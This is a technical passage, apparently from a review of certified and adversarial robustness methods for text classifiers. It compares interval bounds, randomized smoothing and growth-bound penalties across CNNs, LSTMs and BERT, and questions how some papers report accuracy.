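Interval bound propagation replaces the search for adversarial examples with a calculation. For each word, it finds the smallest and largest value of each vector coordinate across all permitted replacements. It then computes the range of possible outputs for each layer in turn. If the correct label's lowest possible score is still above every other label's highest, this proves that no combination of permitted replacements can change the prediction.

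The ranges are often wider than necessary. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1. x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated and returns a range from −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate when a network combines the same uncertain values repeatedly.

Passing ranges of possible values through a network favours shallow CNNs. A WordCNN adds up the vectors in each short window and takes a maximum, so the ranges have few steps in which to widen. An LSTM multiplies uncertain gates by an uncertain state at every word, and the resulting range feeds into the next step. A transformer multiplies queries by keys and then attention weights by values, all computed from the same uncertain vectors, and BERT-base repeats this in each of its 12 layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds grow exponentially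 with depth and give no usable result for BERT.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) derives interval bounds for LSTMs and attention layers, and trains models to minimise the highest loss those bounds allow, which can keep the bounds narrow. The paper reports 75% accuracy against adversarial word substitutions on both IMDB and SNLI.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Yahoo! Answers, the CNN benefited most from training with interval bounds, going from the weakest model without a defence to the strongest of the three older models. It also lost only four points of clean accuracy, compared with 20 for the one-directional LSTM. On IMDB, though, the bidirectional LSTM did slightly better than the CNN. Bouri and Saoud report that one pass through the IMDB training data with interval bounds took five seconds for a CNN and almost five minutes for a bidirectional LSTM.

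*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) proves that, for some IMDB reviews, certain CNNs predict the same label even if an attacker replaces any single word with any other word, not just a synonym.

Randomized smoothing makes certification possible for deeper models because it doesn't depend on the network's internal structure. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and derives a guarantee from how strongly the predictions agree. The causal-intervention paper certifies 76.45% of texts on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp this way. In late 2025, *CluCERT* extended smoothing to large language models, using synonyms from WordNet and word vectors.

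A robustness certificate holds only for the word replacements it covers. Bouri and Saoud list one BERT model defended by SAFER, an earlier smoothing method, with 9.5% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, compared with 10.3% for their undefended BERT.

### What the growth-bound methods achieve

Bouri and Saoud's penalty, which they applied to an LSTM, a CNN and S4, as well as to an LSTM on frozen BERT vectors, also rests on a mathematical bound. With M as the matrix that the penalty keeps small, changing the inputs by δ changes output i by at most

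Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

They call the result 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, but that figure is the accuracy their CNN and bidirectional LSTM kept under the particle swarm attack. Other substitutions could still change the predictions on texts where that attack failed. For the LSTM, they also compute the matrix only for the last step in each direction, which is not enough to bound the effect of changing an arbitrary word in the text.

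In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) add a second penalty, for LSTMs and CNNs only, on how quickly the model's sensitivity changes. Their new bound is the old one plus a term that can't be negative, so it is never tighter for a given model, although they say the penalty gives tighter guarantees. The extra penalty could still make the trained model more robust.

The large gains reported for adding the second penalty may come from a change in how accuracy was measured. On Yahoo! Answers, the CNN's reported accuracy under the swarm attack rises from 67.3% with the first penalty to 90.7% with both. The second figure counts only texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack. These were 63.3% of the total, so its accuracy over all texts was about 57%. If the older figures count all texts, as is usual, the second penalty made the CNN less accurate under attack. On the same assumption,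 using both penalties gives lower accuracy than using the first alone in all 12 comparisons, by amounts from less than one point to about 12.

### Why simpler models may gain more

Chen and Ji don't explain why the LSTM gained so much on IMDB, and any explanation is conjecture. Having more room to improve doesn't explain the gain well, because all four base models started below 4%.

Static word embeddings may make adversarial training more effective. If training moves the vectors of "superb" and "excellent" closer together, they are closer in every text, whereas BERT and DeBERTa may have to learn that the words are similar separately for many contexts. FLAT also gives each word the same importance score in every text, which could help a CNN in particular, although the LSTM gained much less from these scores on SST-2.

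Adversarial fine-tuning may also cause a transformer to lose features it learned in pretraining. The RIFT experiments support this, but preserving those features improved accuracy under attack by at most three points. DeBERTa ended up 21 points behind the LSTM on IMDB.

A less flattering possibility is that the trained LSTM's probabilities misled the attack's search, as the base LSTM's may have done on AG News.

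Simpler models don't always gain more from adversarial training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on IMDB, it added 11.5 points to BERT's accuracy under PWWS and less than two to each older model's. On AG News, it added 26 points to the LSTM's accuracy and 10 to BERT's. Wang and colleagues added altered texts equal to a tenth of the training set, while Chen and Ji attacked half of their IMDB training texts several times. BERT may learn more from a few altered texts, while an LSTM may need many. Training all four models on increasing numbers of altered texts, with several runs of each, would test that.
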